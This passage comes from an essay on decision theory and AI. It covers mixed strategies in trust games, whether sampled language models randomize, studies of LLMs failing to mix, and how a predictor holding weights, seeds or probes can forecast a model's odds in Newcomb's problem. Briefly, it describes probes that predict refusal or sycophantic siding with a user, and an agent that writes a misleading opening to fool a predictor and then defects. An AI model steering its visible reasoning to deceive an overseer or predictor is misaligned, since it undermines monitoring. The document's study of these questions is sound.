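Alice can profit from reading the odds if she has a better alternative than walking out. Kovařík and colleagues add an option of partial trust, which the robot can't tell apart from full trust. Alice might secretly register the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks, which lowers the profit and limits what the robot can steal.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
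|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice now has two thresholds. Full trust is at least as good as partial trust when

20c − 100(1 − c) ≥ 10c − 25(1 − c)

which simplifies to 85c ≥ 75, so c has to be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The printed figure is 88.3%.) Partial trust is at least as good as walking out when c is at least 25/35, or about 71.4%.

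Bob much prefers full trust, so if Alice simulates the robot, he wants her to find that it cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. At exactly 88.2%, full trust and partial trust are each worth $5,882 to her. Bob can't reduce her payoff below this without losing her full trust, and it's more than the $2,000 fee.

But if Bob always sent this robot, Alice could save the fee by trusting partially without looking, and then he would do better to send a defector. At a fee of $2,000, the equilibrium is for Bob to send the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a defector 8% of the time, while Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without looking. These are the average payoffs in thousands of dollars, after the fee:

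| | 88.2% robot | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Alice simulates | 3.9, 29.4 | −2, 0 |
| Alice trusts partially without looking | 5.9, 11.8 | −25, 25 |

Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

Alice gains nothing from simulating when she finds the 88.2% robot, since partial trust would have been worth just as much to her. The fee protects her from the defector, which would steal $25,000 from her 8% of the time, or $2,000 on average. Bob decided which robot to send before she looked, so she can recognize the defector by its odds. But she can't foresee the 88.2% robot's own toss, so it still robs her 11.8% of the time that she trusts it.

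Bob could choose from infinitely many robots, but Kovařík and colleagues show that you only need to consider a finite number. In this game, the relevant robots are the two at Alice's thresholds and the pure defector. The 71.4% robot earns Bob about $14,300 whether or not Alice simulates, so he has no reason to switch to it. The equilibrium exists as long as the fee is below about $4,760.

### Which games benefit

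There is probably no quick test for whether mixed-strategy simulation helps in a given game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns any network of points and links into a game. Without simulation, the players can get 1 each if the network contains a certain pattern, and otherwise they get nothing. With simulation, there is always an equilibrium that gives Bob 1 and Alice 1 minus the fee. Simulation therefore helps exactly when the pattern is missing, and checking whether a network contains the pattern is already known to be NP-hard.

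They can say more about particular kinds of games. Partial trust helps if it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. In the example, partial trust lets her gain 10 at a risk of 25, while full trust lets her gain 20 at a risk of 100. If partial trust risked 50 instead, it would be equivalent for her to tossing a fair coin between full trust and walking out. Both thresholds would then be 83.3%, and simulating would again be a waste of money. Bob's payoff from full trust also has to be high enough, or he'd settle for partial trust.

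The robot also must not know how much Alice trusts it. If it knew, Bob could program it to cooperate 83.3% of the time under full trust and to defect every time under partial trust. Partial trust would then be useless to Alice, and she would earn nothing again. More generally, if the robot sees Alice's move before acting, mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than the ones they already had, assuming the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both. The original loan is one of these games, because the robot acts only after Alice has lent the money.

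Simulation can also help when two people have to coordinate as well as trust each other. In one example, Alice and Bob each choose one of two projects or opt out. If they choose different projects, both get 0, and anyone who opts out gets 1. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game in which both get 20 if Bob cooperates, but Alice gets −99 and Bob gets 40 if he defects. If Alice walks out of the trust game, Bob gets −99 and she gets 10 in one project or 9 in the other.

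Without simulation, both opt out, because Bob would defect, Alice would walk out, and Bob would lose 99. With simulation, in one equilibrium, Bob usually sends a robot to the project that Alice prefers and sometimes to the other one, and in each case the robot cooperates just enough to keep her trust. Trusting then gives Alice the same payoff as walking out, which is 9 or 10, compared with 1 from opting out. With a fee of 2, she averages about 7.8 and Bob about 21.7.

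This equilibrium is less robust than the one with partial trust. If Bob chose his favourite project slightly too often, Alice would simulate every time. He would then always choose that project, she'd have no reason to simulate, and they'd both end up opting out.

### When reading the act is worse

Being able to read the act can also prevent a deal. In 2023, Kovařík and colleagues described a start-up that would earn Alice and Bob 100 each. Bob keeps his share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. If Alice guesses the password, she gets 200, but a wrong guess sends her to jail, a payoff of −999. Her chance of guessing right is one in 456,976, so she doesn't try. But if she could easily simulate Bob's choice of password, she would rob him, so he wouldn't agree to the start-up.

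With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice would learn only that Bob picks his letters at random, so his money would be safe. Kovařík and colleagues use this to build a game where both players are better off if Alice can read Bob's odds, but not if she can read his act. They start with the partial-trust game, let either player opt out at a cost of 200 to each of them, and make Bob protect anything he earns with a password. If Alice can read only odds, the partial-trust equilibrium still works. If she can read acts, Bob opts out almost every time, and both do worse than if she had walked out.

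## Whether a sampled language model is a randomizing agent

Bob's robot has a random number generator, and Bob sets its odds. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, also comes with a random number generator, but it's less clear who sets the odds, or whether anyone does. If you give the same model Newcomb's problem twice, it may take one box the first time and both boxes the second, only because the generator produced different numbers.

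### From scores to a choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*. The software around the network turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule that Bell and colleagues' learner applied to its reward estimates. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score ÷ T), where T is the temperature, set by the user or the company running the model. The software then uses a random number generator to pick a token with those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network scores the tokens again.

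Suppose the model has to answer Newcomb's problem with a single token, "one" or "two", and every other token scores too low to matter. If "one" scores higher than "two" by d, the model one-boxes with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

When the gap d is 2, this gives:

| Temperature | Odds of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0 (always take the highest score) | 1 |

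The network does the same calculation in every row. Raising the temperature brings p closer to 0.5 but never below it, so the lower-scoring answer never becomes the more likely one.

Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.95. At a temperature of 0.5, it would drop "two" and raise p from 0.98 to 1. Against a predictor that fills the box only if p = 1, this would raise the model's average winnings from $18 to $1,000,000.

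The odds of each output therefore depend on both the network and the sampling settings. *Heads or Tails* (2025) uses the distinction between network and settings to explain why a model may fail to imitate a coin. If the network slightly favours "Heads" and the software always takes the top token, the model answers "Heads" every time. If the software samples properly but the network's probabilities are wrong, the answers are biased.

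For short answers, you can read p from the network without sampling. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) does this for coin flips, because estimates from samples were often unreliable. The word "tails" may take two tokens, so the method combines the probabilities of the pieces and then rescales so that the probabilities of the allowed answers add up to 1.

### When the model reasons first

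Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the generator draws every token of it. If each token in a 500-token argument had a 99% chance of coming next, the chance of getting that exact argument would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the model would rarely write the same argument twice.

By the time the model reaches its answer, the argument has usually settled it. Suppose 80% of the arguments it might write favour one-boxing, the rest favour two-boxing, and the final token agrees with the argument 99.9% of the time. Then

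p = 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.7994

Nearly all of the randomness is in which argument the model writes. Once the argument is written, a given answer has probability 0.999 or 0.001 at the last token. This is like Bob rolling a die at home and then sending a robot that always plays rock.

If nearly every argument ends up in the same place, p will be close to 0 or 1, however much the wording varies.

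A model that answers with a single token can't revise its answer after the token is sampled, because that token is the answer. A reasoning model can read what it has written so far and reconsider. But the tokens in which it reconsiders are also sampled, so the 0.7994 already includes any change of mind.

### Does sampling amount to a mixed strategy?

An agent with a mixed strategy chooses its act at random with set probabilities, which is almost how a sampled language model works. For a given prompt and settings, the probabilities are fixed, and a random number generator outside the network draws the act. The network can't see or influence this generator. Two copies of a model with separate generators randomize independently, as Cooper and colleagues' results require, unlike copies of a person who uses Neal's phone-number trick.

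The generator is usually pseudo-random, so it produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same number, or seed. A commenter under *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 LessWrong post, suspects that models know this. If they can be predicted perfectly, they could never take both boxes and find the million. The post's author replied that almost all models now run at a temperature above zero. The distribution of their answers is still predictable, but so is the distribution of people's answers.

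A seeded generator can still be random for the agent that uses it. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of learning includes the example of a bet on very distant binary digits of π. The digits are fixed, but the agent can't calculate them, so it learns to value the bet at 1/2, as it would a coin toss. By that standard, a seeded generator is random for the network, though not for a predictor who has the seed.

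The case against calling a sampled language model a randomizing agent is that nobody chose the odds. Zollman's agent takes a particular coin from the drawer, but nobody decided that a model should one-box with probability 0.88. The model's scores came out of training, and whoever set the temperature may only have wanted more varied prose. If a user lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, that probability rises to 0.98, and it would be odd to say that the model has adopted a new strategy. Nozick's endnote was also about people who *consciously* randomize, and a model can be sampled even if its reasoning never mentions chance.

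People don't choose the noise in their brains either, but on Zollman's account, someone who wavers because of that noise isn't playing a mixed strategy. The comparison therefore suggests that a sampled model is like a person who can't decide, rather than one who decides by tossing a coin.

Neal excludes AIs from the standard problem and considers them separately. His human participants must be free to change their minds while they think, in the ordinary sense of "free", which doesn't require indeterminism. A reasoning model has time to think, unlike a model that has to reply with one token, but sampling wouldn't make it any freer in Neal's sense than it is at a temperature of zero.

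"Randomizing" can mean several things. A model is *sampled* if a random number generator picks its acts, which is true of any model run at a temperature above zero, even an untrained one that writes gibberish. Its odds *track reasons* if they change when the considerations change, for example if it one-boxes more often when the hidden prize is larger. It *sets its odds* if it decides that some probability, say 0.7, is right and then acts with that probability.

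An odds predictor can treat all of these models alike, because its fill function depends only on p. Sampling is therefore enough for a model to face such a predictor with odds strictly between 0 and 1. But doing well may take more than sampling, because against a threshold of 0.5, the highest expected payoff, $1,000,500, goes to an agent that can hold its odds at 0.5.

### Odds that track reasons

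In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put nine models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told the model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. A very similar player is a little like Newcomb's predictor, because your choice is evidence about theirs.

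When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. The change was sudden for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4, and spread over several levels for Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but went back to defecting above that. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

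Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and then calculated expected values, as EDT does. An agent that always takes the act with the higher expected value would switch suddenly at some score, so a sudden switch is a sign that a model's odds track reasons, but not that it is mixing. The in-between odds of Gemini and Grok look more like wavering near the switching point than a mixture they had chosen. Ten samples also can't rule out a fair amount of chance, since a model that cooperated 26% of the time would still defect in all ten about one time in 20.

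In a game where mixing is the right answer, it's easier to tell the difference. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a version of matching pennies in which Row wants to match Column and Column wants to avoid a match. These are the prizes in one version, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

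In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, which makes Left and Right equally good for Column, and Column plays Left one time in eight. Foster also used top-left prizes of $200 and $400 for Row. These change how often Column should play Left, but Row should still play Top half the time, because Row's equilibrium probabilities depend only on Column's prizes.

Foster tested six models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which anyone can download, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which run on their makers' computers. When the models reasoned first and Row's top-left prize was eight times the base prize, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In the laboratory experiment that Foster took the game from, 96% of the people chose Top. The odds of choosing Top depend on a reason, the size of Row's own prize, but this makes Row exploitable, because Column can play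 Right every time and collect nearly $200 per game instead of the equilibrium average of $150.

In the $200 version, the two acts are equally attractive, and the models chose Top about half the time. They did so because they almost always chose whichever act the prompt listed first, and Foster had listed each act first half the time. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed act in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. The models were breaking ties by list order rather than mixing, just as Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer picks the box that comes first in the alphabet. An opponent who saw the prompt would know what they were going to do.

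When the models answered with a single token, their choices were more random, but some of that randomness depended on irrelevant details. Qwen3.8 chose an act 29 percentage points less often when the act was labeled J than when it was labeled F.

Foster also read a random sample of 68 replies from the games with larger prizes. All 16 from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 that Haiku wrote as Column worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single act. One Gemma reply noted that the equilibrium amounted to flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

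### Asking for particular odds

You can also tell a model what probabilities to use. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sampled 100 answers for each probability. When asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 2% of the time. It and seven other models nearly always answered "0" when the target was below one half and "1" when it was above.

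Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, had almost no effect. The softmax formula suggests why. If the model has already settled on 0 by the time it answers, 0 has a much higher score than the other answer. With a gap of 10 between the scores, the other answer has a probability of about 0.005% at a temperature of 1 and only 0.7% at a temperature of 2.

Yang and Zhang got the same result from a practical problem. A fragment of genetic sequence fits genes A and B equally well, and of the fragments already matched, 1,000 belong to A and 1,500 to B. To keep the totals accurate, a model should assign such a fragment to A 40% of the time. All five models they tested calculated the 40% figure, but then nearly always chose B.

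Foster repeated the basic test on the six newer models, with nine target probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the models reasoned first and the target wasn't 50%, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Haiku and Gemini took the more likely act every time. Luna took the less likely act in 6 of 960 replies, when following the instructions would have produced about 166. Reasoning made the models match the target probabilities less closely. Nemotron took the less likely act 1,450 times out of 3,840 when it answered immediately and 46 times when it reasoned, and Qwen3.8's average distance from the target rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points with reasoning.

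Training is probably part of the explanation. Yang and Zhang suspect reinforcement learning on questions that have a single correct answer, which would discourage variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) compared models trained to follow instructions with their base versions, which had not yet had that training. In every family they could compare, the instruction-tuned model was worse at sampling than its base, and the gap grew with each stage of training. But the tuned models could still describe the distribution accurately when asked to state it in a single answer. When the models were used to predict how people would respond to a survey, asking for the distribution gave less than half the error of sampling answers one by one.

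Showing a model its earlier choices doesn't help much either. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a target of 50%, and five of the six moved close to the target by switching acts 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each act, whereas a fair coin would do this in about 12. Anyone who knew this could work out the tenth choice from the first nine. Aaronson's "f" and "d" program beat people because they have a milder version of the same habit.

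### Giving the model a coin

In another part of the experiment, Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. A model could use it up to four times per decision or ignore it, and the prompt said that the model's final answer was what counted, not the number. These are the average misses over the nine targets, in percentage points, for models that reasoned first:

| Model | Replies per target | Without the tool | With the tool | Expected from exact mixing |
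|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 120 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 120 | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 120 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 480 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 480 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 480 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Always taking the likelier act would give an average miss of at least 15.4, so without the tool the models almost always did this. With the tool, they were about as accurate as exact mixing would be. They also followed the toss, although nothing forced them to. Over the unequal targets, Gemma 4 took the less likely act 663 times and the other two downloadable models took it 667 times each, compared with 666 under exact mixing.

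A model with a tool can deliberately set the odds of its actions. It can't do this with the generator that draws its tokens, because it can't control that generator.

Models differ in how often they use the tool when they aren't told what odds to use. In the matching pennies game, Haiku drew a number in nearly every decision, and its choices came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were symmetrical. When Row's top-left prize was larger, it used the tool in only 7% and kept playing Top. Foster estimated that an opponent who had studied the choices of Gemma 4, Gemini, Qwen3.8 or Nemotron could earn between 4% and 14% more than the equilibrium payoff, even though all four had the tool. Against Haiku and Luna, the estimated gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

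An earlier study, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), also had the system supply random options, so it tested only whether a model recognizes when to use them. It describes a human player with no knowledge of game theory who began using prime numbers to randomize after several rounds.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) gives the model part of the randomness. The prompt describes the target odds and includes a toss from another coin, which the model either accepts or rejects in favor of a new toss. To turn a fair coin into one that gives "1" 30% of the time, for example, the model should accept every 0 and three sevenths of the 1s. This reduces the bias, but the model still has to randomize when it chooses which 1s to accept.

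### Answers to Newcomb-like questions

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some ask what a particular theory would recommend, and these have a correct answer. Others ask what the agent should do when EDT and CDT disagree. Models that understood the theories better tended to side with EDT more often.

According to Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes. Each model runs with its maker's default sampling settings and the most reasoning available, so its score depends on those settings as well as on the network.

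Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying network, reports the same trend among recent Claude models. Agreement with EDT also rises when a model spends more effort on reasoning. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning should push models towards CDT, since many of its algorithms select for acts that cause high reward. The learners in the Bell paper did move towards CDT, but language models' answers to these questions have moved towards EDT.

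Apparent agreement with EDT may be agreement with functional decision theory, because the two give the same answer to most of the questions. Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a related theory recommends in 102 transcripts. In 90 of them it concluded that the recommendation matched EDT's, and it always followed it. In the other 12 it concluded that the recommendation matched CDT's and not EDT's, and it followed it in 10.

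One of these was a version of the termite letter, with a corporate scandal in place of the termites. Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it also recognized the puzzle, named the paper it came from, and noted that the expected answer was "No". Its probability of refusing may be close to 1 because it recalls the literature, rather than for the reason functional decision theory gives.

A model's overall score on the attitude questions doesn't determine its probability of giving the EDT answer to any one of them. A model with an 80% agreement rate might always give the EDT answer to 104 questions and never to the other 26, or it might give the EDT answer to each question with probability 0.8. Distinguishing these cases requires running the same question repeatedly.

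A member of the team behind the questions reported results from repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model. In a single run, Opus had disagreed with EDT on 8 questions. Over several runs, it fell short of full agreement on 17, and on another 16 that the team considers poor tests of a model's attitude. This suggests that at least some of its answers change from run to run. Others seem firm, since Opus said no all four times it was asked whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that the agent she is training will lean towards CDT.

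Language models almost unanimously endorse one-boxing in the original problem. *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* reported this in June 2025 and noted that models often mention CDT's advice only as a point against CDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found the same in seven models from early 2026. Philosophers are much more divided. David Freeborn gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers' opinions, and they often agreed with one another on questions that split the philosophers, according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views Do AIs Take?*

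The 2026 post also asked the seven models what they would do if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing. The author took this as a sign that they weren't answering from principle, but EDT recommends switching unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. With a 99% predictor, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched, so its answer followed the expected values that EDT uses. Grok 4 got about the same two figures and still took one box.

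Each model also reported its confidence in its answer, which can differ from how often it would give that answer. DeepSeek reported 70% confidence in one-boxing, but judging by how models handle stated probabilities, it would probably one-box in nearly every run. The reported confidence can also vary between samples. In two replies, ChatGPT reported more confidence in its answer to Newcomb's problem than in its answer to Sleeping Beauty, and in another it reported less.

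The author says that each question should ideally be run thousands of times per model. A single run can easily miss randomization. If all seven models one-boxed with probability 0.9, there would be a 48% chance that they would all one-box when asked once. Even 100 runs would often miss rare two-boxing, since a model that one-boxes with probability 0.99 has a 37% chance of doing so every time.

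## Predicting a language model's odds instead of its answer

A predictor that can only chat with a model has to estimate its odds of one-boxing by asking many times and counting how often it one-boxes. A predictor that has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can examine the model's computation directly. What it can learn this way depends on whether the model answers at once or reasons first, and on whether the predictor also has the seed of the random number generator.

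### What the weights, the prompt and the seed reveal

Suppose a model answers with a single token and one-boxes with probability p = 0.8808 (about 0.88) at a temperature of 1. The predictor can read this probability from the network without sampling, so there is no sampling error.

Rounding can still shift a model's computed odds slightly when a computer repeats the same calculation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies this variation in token probabilities. The shift matters mainly when the odds are exactly at a threshold, which is where an evidential decision theorist wants them.

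If the model reasons before answering, the predictor can still read the probabilities of the next token, but the odds of the final answer are a sum over every argument the model might write. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of just 20 tokens. So the predictor has to run the model many times and count the answers. If the true odds of one-boxing are 0.88, an estimate from 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.88 × 0.12 / 30). A predictor that saw the model one-box in 26 of 30 runs couldn't rule out odds as low as 0.7 or as high as 0.95. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 1,050 runs.

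In-between odds seem to be common in reasoning models. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran four open models ten times on each prompt from six tests of behaviour, such as whether the model refuses a request or sides with a user who is in the wrong. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced both behaviours across the ten runs. Ten runs will have missed some prompts with in-between odds, since a model with 0.88 odds of one behaviour does the same thing ten times in a row 28% of the time.

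They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to forecast the odds after each sentence of reasoning. It picked the more likely behaviour 64% to 91% of the time, and its estimates of the odds were off by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on average. An estimate from thirty runs would typically be off by about 0.05 for this model, but the probe can make its estimate before any run finishes.

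A model's choice is sometimes nearly settled before it writes any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes applied before the reasoning began had over 90% accuracy, in all four cases, at predicting whether a model would call a tool. A probe's expected accuracy can't exceed the average probability of the model's more likely choice, so that probability must already have averaged at least 90%. If choices in Newcomb's problem were this nearly settled in advance, knowing a model's odds would be nearly as good as knowing its answer.

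To predict the answer itself, a predictor needs more than the random seed. Hydari and Iqbal describe a model's output as a sample until someone fixes the state of the random number generator. After that, the output depends only on the weights, the context, the sampling settings, the generator's state and the numerical details of the computation. A predictor that controls all five can run the model in advance, see which boxes it takes, and fill the opaque box accordingly, because the real run will give the same answer.

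The numerical details are the hardest to control. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

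When the lab replaced the routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in another test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports building on this work to make SGLang, another open-source program for running models, deterministic.

Without such routines, a predictor that has the seed would also need to know how many other requests the server will handle at the same time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. So even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee odds of exactly 0 or 1. If the Feynman token had decided between one box and two, the odds of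 one-boxing would have been 0.992. Under the rule that only models certain to one-box find the million, such a model would win $8 on average.

Tools also make a model's answer harder to predict from its seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page from changing. Knowing the seed wouldn't tell a predictor what number the model gets from a separate random-number tool, like the one Foster supplied.

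### One model, several predictors

Here is what the same model, with p = 0.8808, wins against different predictors:

| How the predictor decides | Box is full | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Has the seed, fills the box if the model will one-box | 88.1% | $880,916 |
| Knows p, fills the box with probability p | 88.1% | $880,916 |
| Runs the model 3 times, follows the majority | 96.1% | $960,879 |
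| Runs the model 11 times, follows the majority | 99.9% | $999,344 |
| Knows p, fills the box if p is at least 1/2 | 100% | $1,000,119 |
| Knows p, fills the box only if p = 1 | 0% | $119 |
| Runs the model 30 times, fills the box only if every run one-boxes | 2.2% | $22,315 |

Each average includes the same $119, because the model takes the extra $1,000 in 11.9% of games. The rest of each average depends on the rule for filling the box.

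The $119 row applies Nozick's rule literally, as a rule about odds. But his endnote penalizes only conscious randomizing. If drawing tokens doesn't count as conscious, the being just makes its best guess, which is one-boxing, and the model wins an average of $1,000,119, exactly $1,000,000 more.

The rows with repeated runs show what happens when a predictor has to estimate p instead of reading it. It then applies its rule to the number of runs that one-box, so it is equivalent to the predictor that runs several simulations. Under the proportional rule, this doesn't change the average result, even with a single run, because the fraction of runs that one-box is p on average. Under other rules it can matter a lot. Suppose the predictor is meant to fill the box only if p is at least 0.9. A predictor that knows p leaves the box empty for this model, but one that estimates p from 30 runs fills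 it if at least 27 of them one-box, which happens 51% of the time.

Estimating the odds also leaves the model unsure whether its run is the real one, because each of the predictor's runs starts from the same prompt. With three runs and a majority vote, it has a 3/4 chance of being in one of the predictor's runs. The other two disagree 21% of the time, and its answer then decides the vote. By the calculation that Neal used for human participants, one-boxing therefore has an expected payoff about $157,000 higher, even for a causal decision theorist.

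With 31 runs, the chance that the other 30 split evenly is about 1 in 3 million at these odds, but a vote for one-boxing is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1 in 31,000. The model would therefore do slightly better to two-box more often, and its best odds of one-boxing are about 0.83. So a more careful estimate of the odds gives the model a reason to one-box less often.

### Forking tokens

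Each token a model writes after the prompt can change the odds of what it will finally do. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured this for GPT-3.5. They took one of the model's answers, went back to each token in it, swapped in each likely alternative, and let the model continue from there 30 times. They then counted the final answers to estimate the odds at every point in the text.

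In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" and almost all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The method measured a confidence of about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. A predictor that used only the last token would miss the model's earlier uncertainty.

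They called such places forking tokens. The share of answers with at least one sudden change ranged from 0% in a coin-tracking task to 63% in a task of joining the last letters of names. Some forks looked trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". Kortukov and colleagues found a similar case, in which a model was 70% likely to comply with a request if it began its reasoning with "Okay" and 40% likely if it began with "Alright".

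Part of the apparent sensitivity came from small samples. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two smaller models with up to 1,000 continuations per position. Most of the jitter disappeared, leaving long flat stretches broken by a few sharp changes. The remaining noise fell almost exactly as one over the square root of the number of runs, as it should if each run is an independent draw. Pooling counts from neighbouring positions within the flat stretches made 30 runs per position about as accurate as 100. The paper tested only multiple-choice questions, and at the largest changes pooling did slightly worse than raw counts.

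In mathematics, the forks may be less arbitrary than the bracket suggests. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports that, on problems from a 2024 competition, 83% of forking points came during or right after a key reasoning step.

### Predicting later in the text

Because the model's output can fork as it is written, the predictor's odds depend on when it chooses to look. If it reads only the prompt, the odds are 0.88. If it also reads part of the reasoning, the odds are usually closer to 0 or 1, and after the last token it knows the answer.

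Suppose the model's first sentence is a fork. In 80% of runs it opens in a way that leaves the odds of one-boxing at 0.99, and in 20% in a way that leaves them at about 0.44. The average is still 0.88, and it has to be, because the odds at the prompt already allow for every opening the model might write. These are the results for two rules, depending on when the predictor looks:

| Predictor looks | Proportional rule: average | Prediction is right | Threshold of 1/2: average | Prediction is right |
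|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the prompt | $880,916 | 79.0% | $1,000,119 | 88.1% |
| After the first sentence | $880,916 | 88.5% | $800,119 | 90.3% |
| After the answer | $880,916 | 100% | $880,916 | 100% |

Under the proportional rule, the timing of the predictor's reading affects its accuracy but not the model's average winnings. An odds predictor and an outcome predictor are therefore the two ends of a scale, with a range of readings in between.

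Under the threshold rule, the model does best if the predictor looks early, because the predictor treats a 0.88 probability of one-boxing as certain. If it looks after the first sentence, a fifth of the runs have fallen just below the threshold and lose the million, even though 44% of those runs go on to one-box. If it looks at the end, its prediction matches each run's choice.

A predictor with the weights can also learn more from a half-finished argument than someone who only reads it. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on the activations of the model writing the text and another on the activations of a different model reading it. The first probe forecast the writing model's odds more accurately, with an error of 0.11 against the second's 0.19 on the paper's measure. In one worked example, altering the writing model's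 activations could also steer it towards a different answer, but had almost no effect after the forking token. This is a small study of one small model, though it fits the idea that the decision happens at the fork.

A predictor that looks later makes a worse Newcomb problem, because whatever the model wrote before then can affect what goes in the box. A causal decision theorist would write an opening that made one-boxing look likely, then take both boxes. For this reason, Neal requires ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box. He calls it "ridiculous" to base a Newcomb problem on brain signals that appear less than half a second before a person is aware of deciding, as Peter Slezak had suggested. A predictor that reads a model's scores just before the answer token has the same problem, since it will almost always be right but the model has already finished thinking.

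### Does the model know its own odds?

For an odds predictor, the advice depends on whether the model knows p, its probability of one-boxing. If it knows that p is 0.88, EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing, as they do for a person who knows their own odds. Suppose instead that the predictor uses the proportional rule and the model thinks p is equally likely to be 0.88 or 0.12. One-boxing is then evidence that p is 0.88. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth about $790,000 and two-boxing about $210,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing while CDT still recommends two-boxing.

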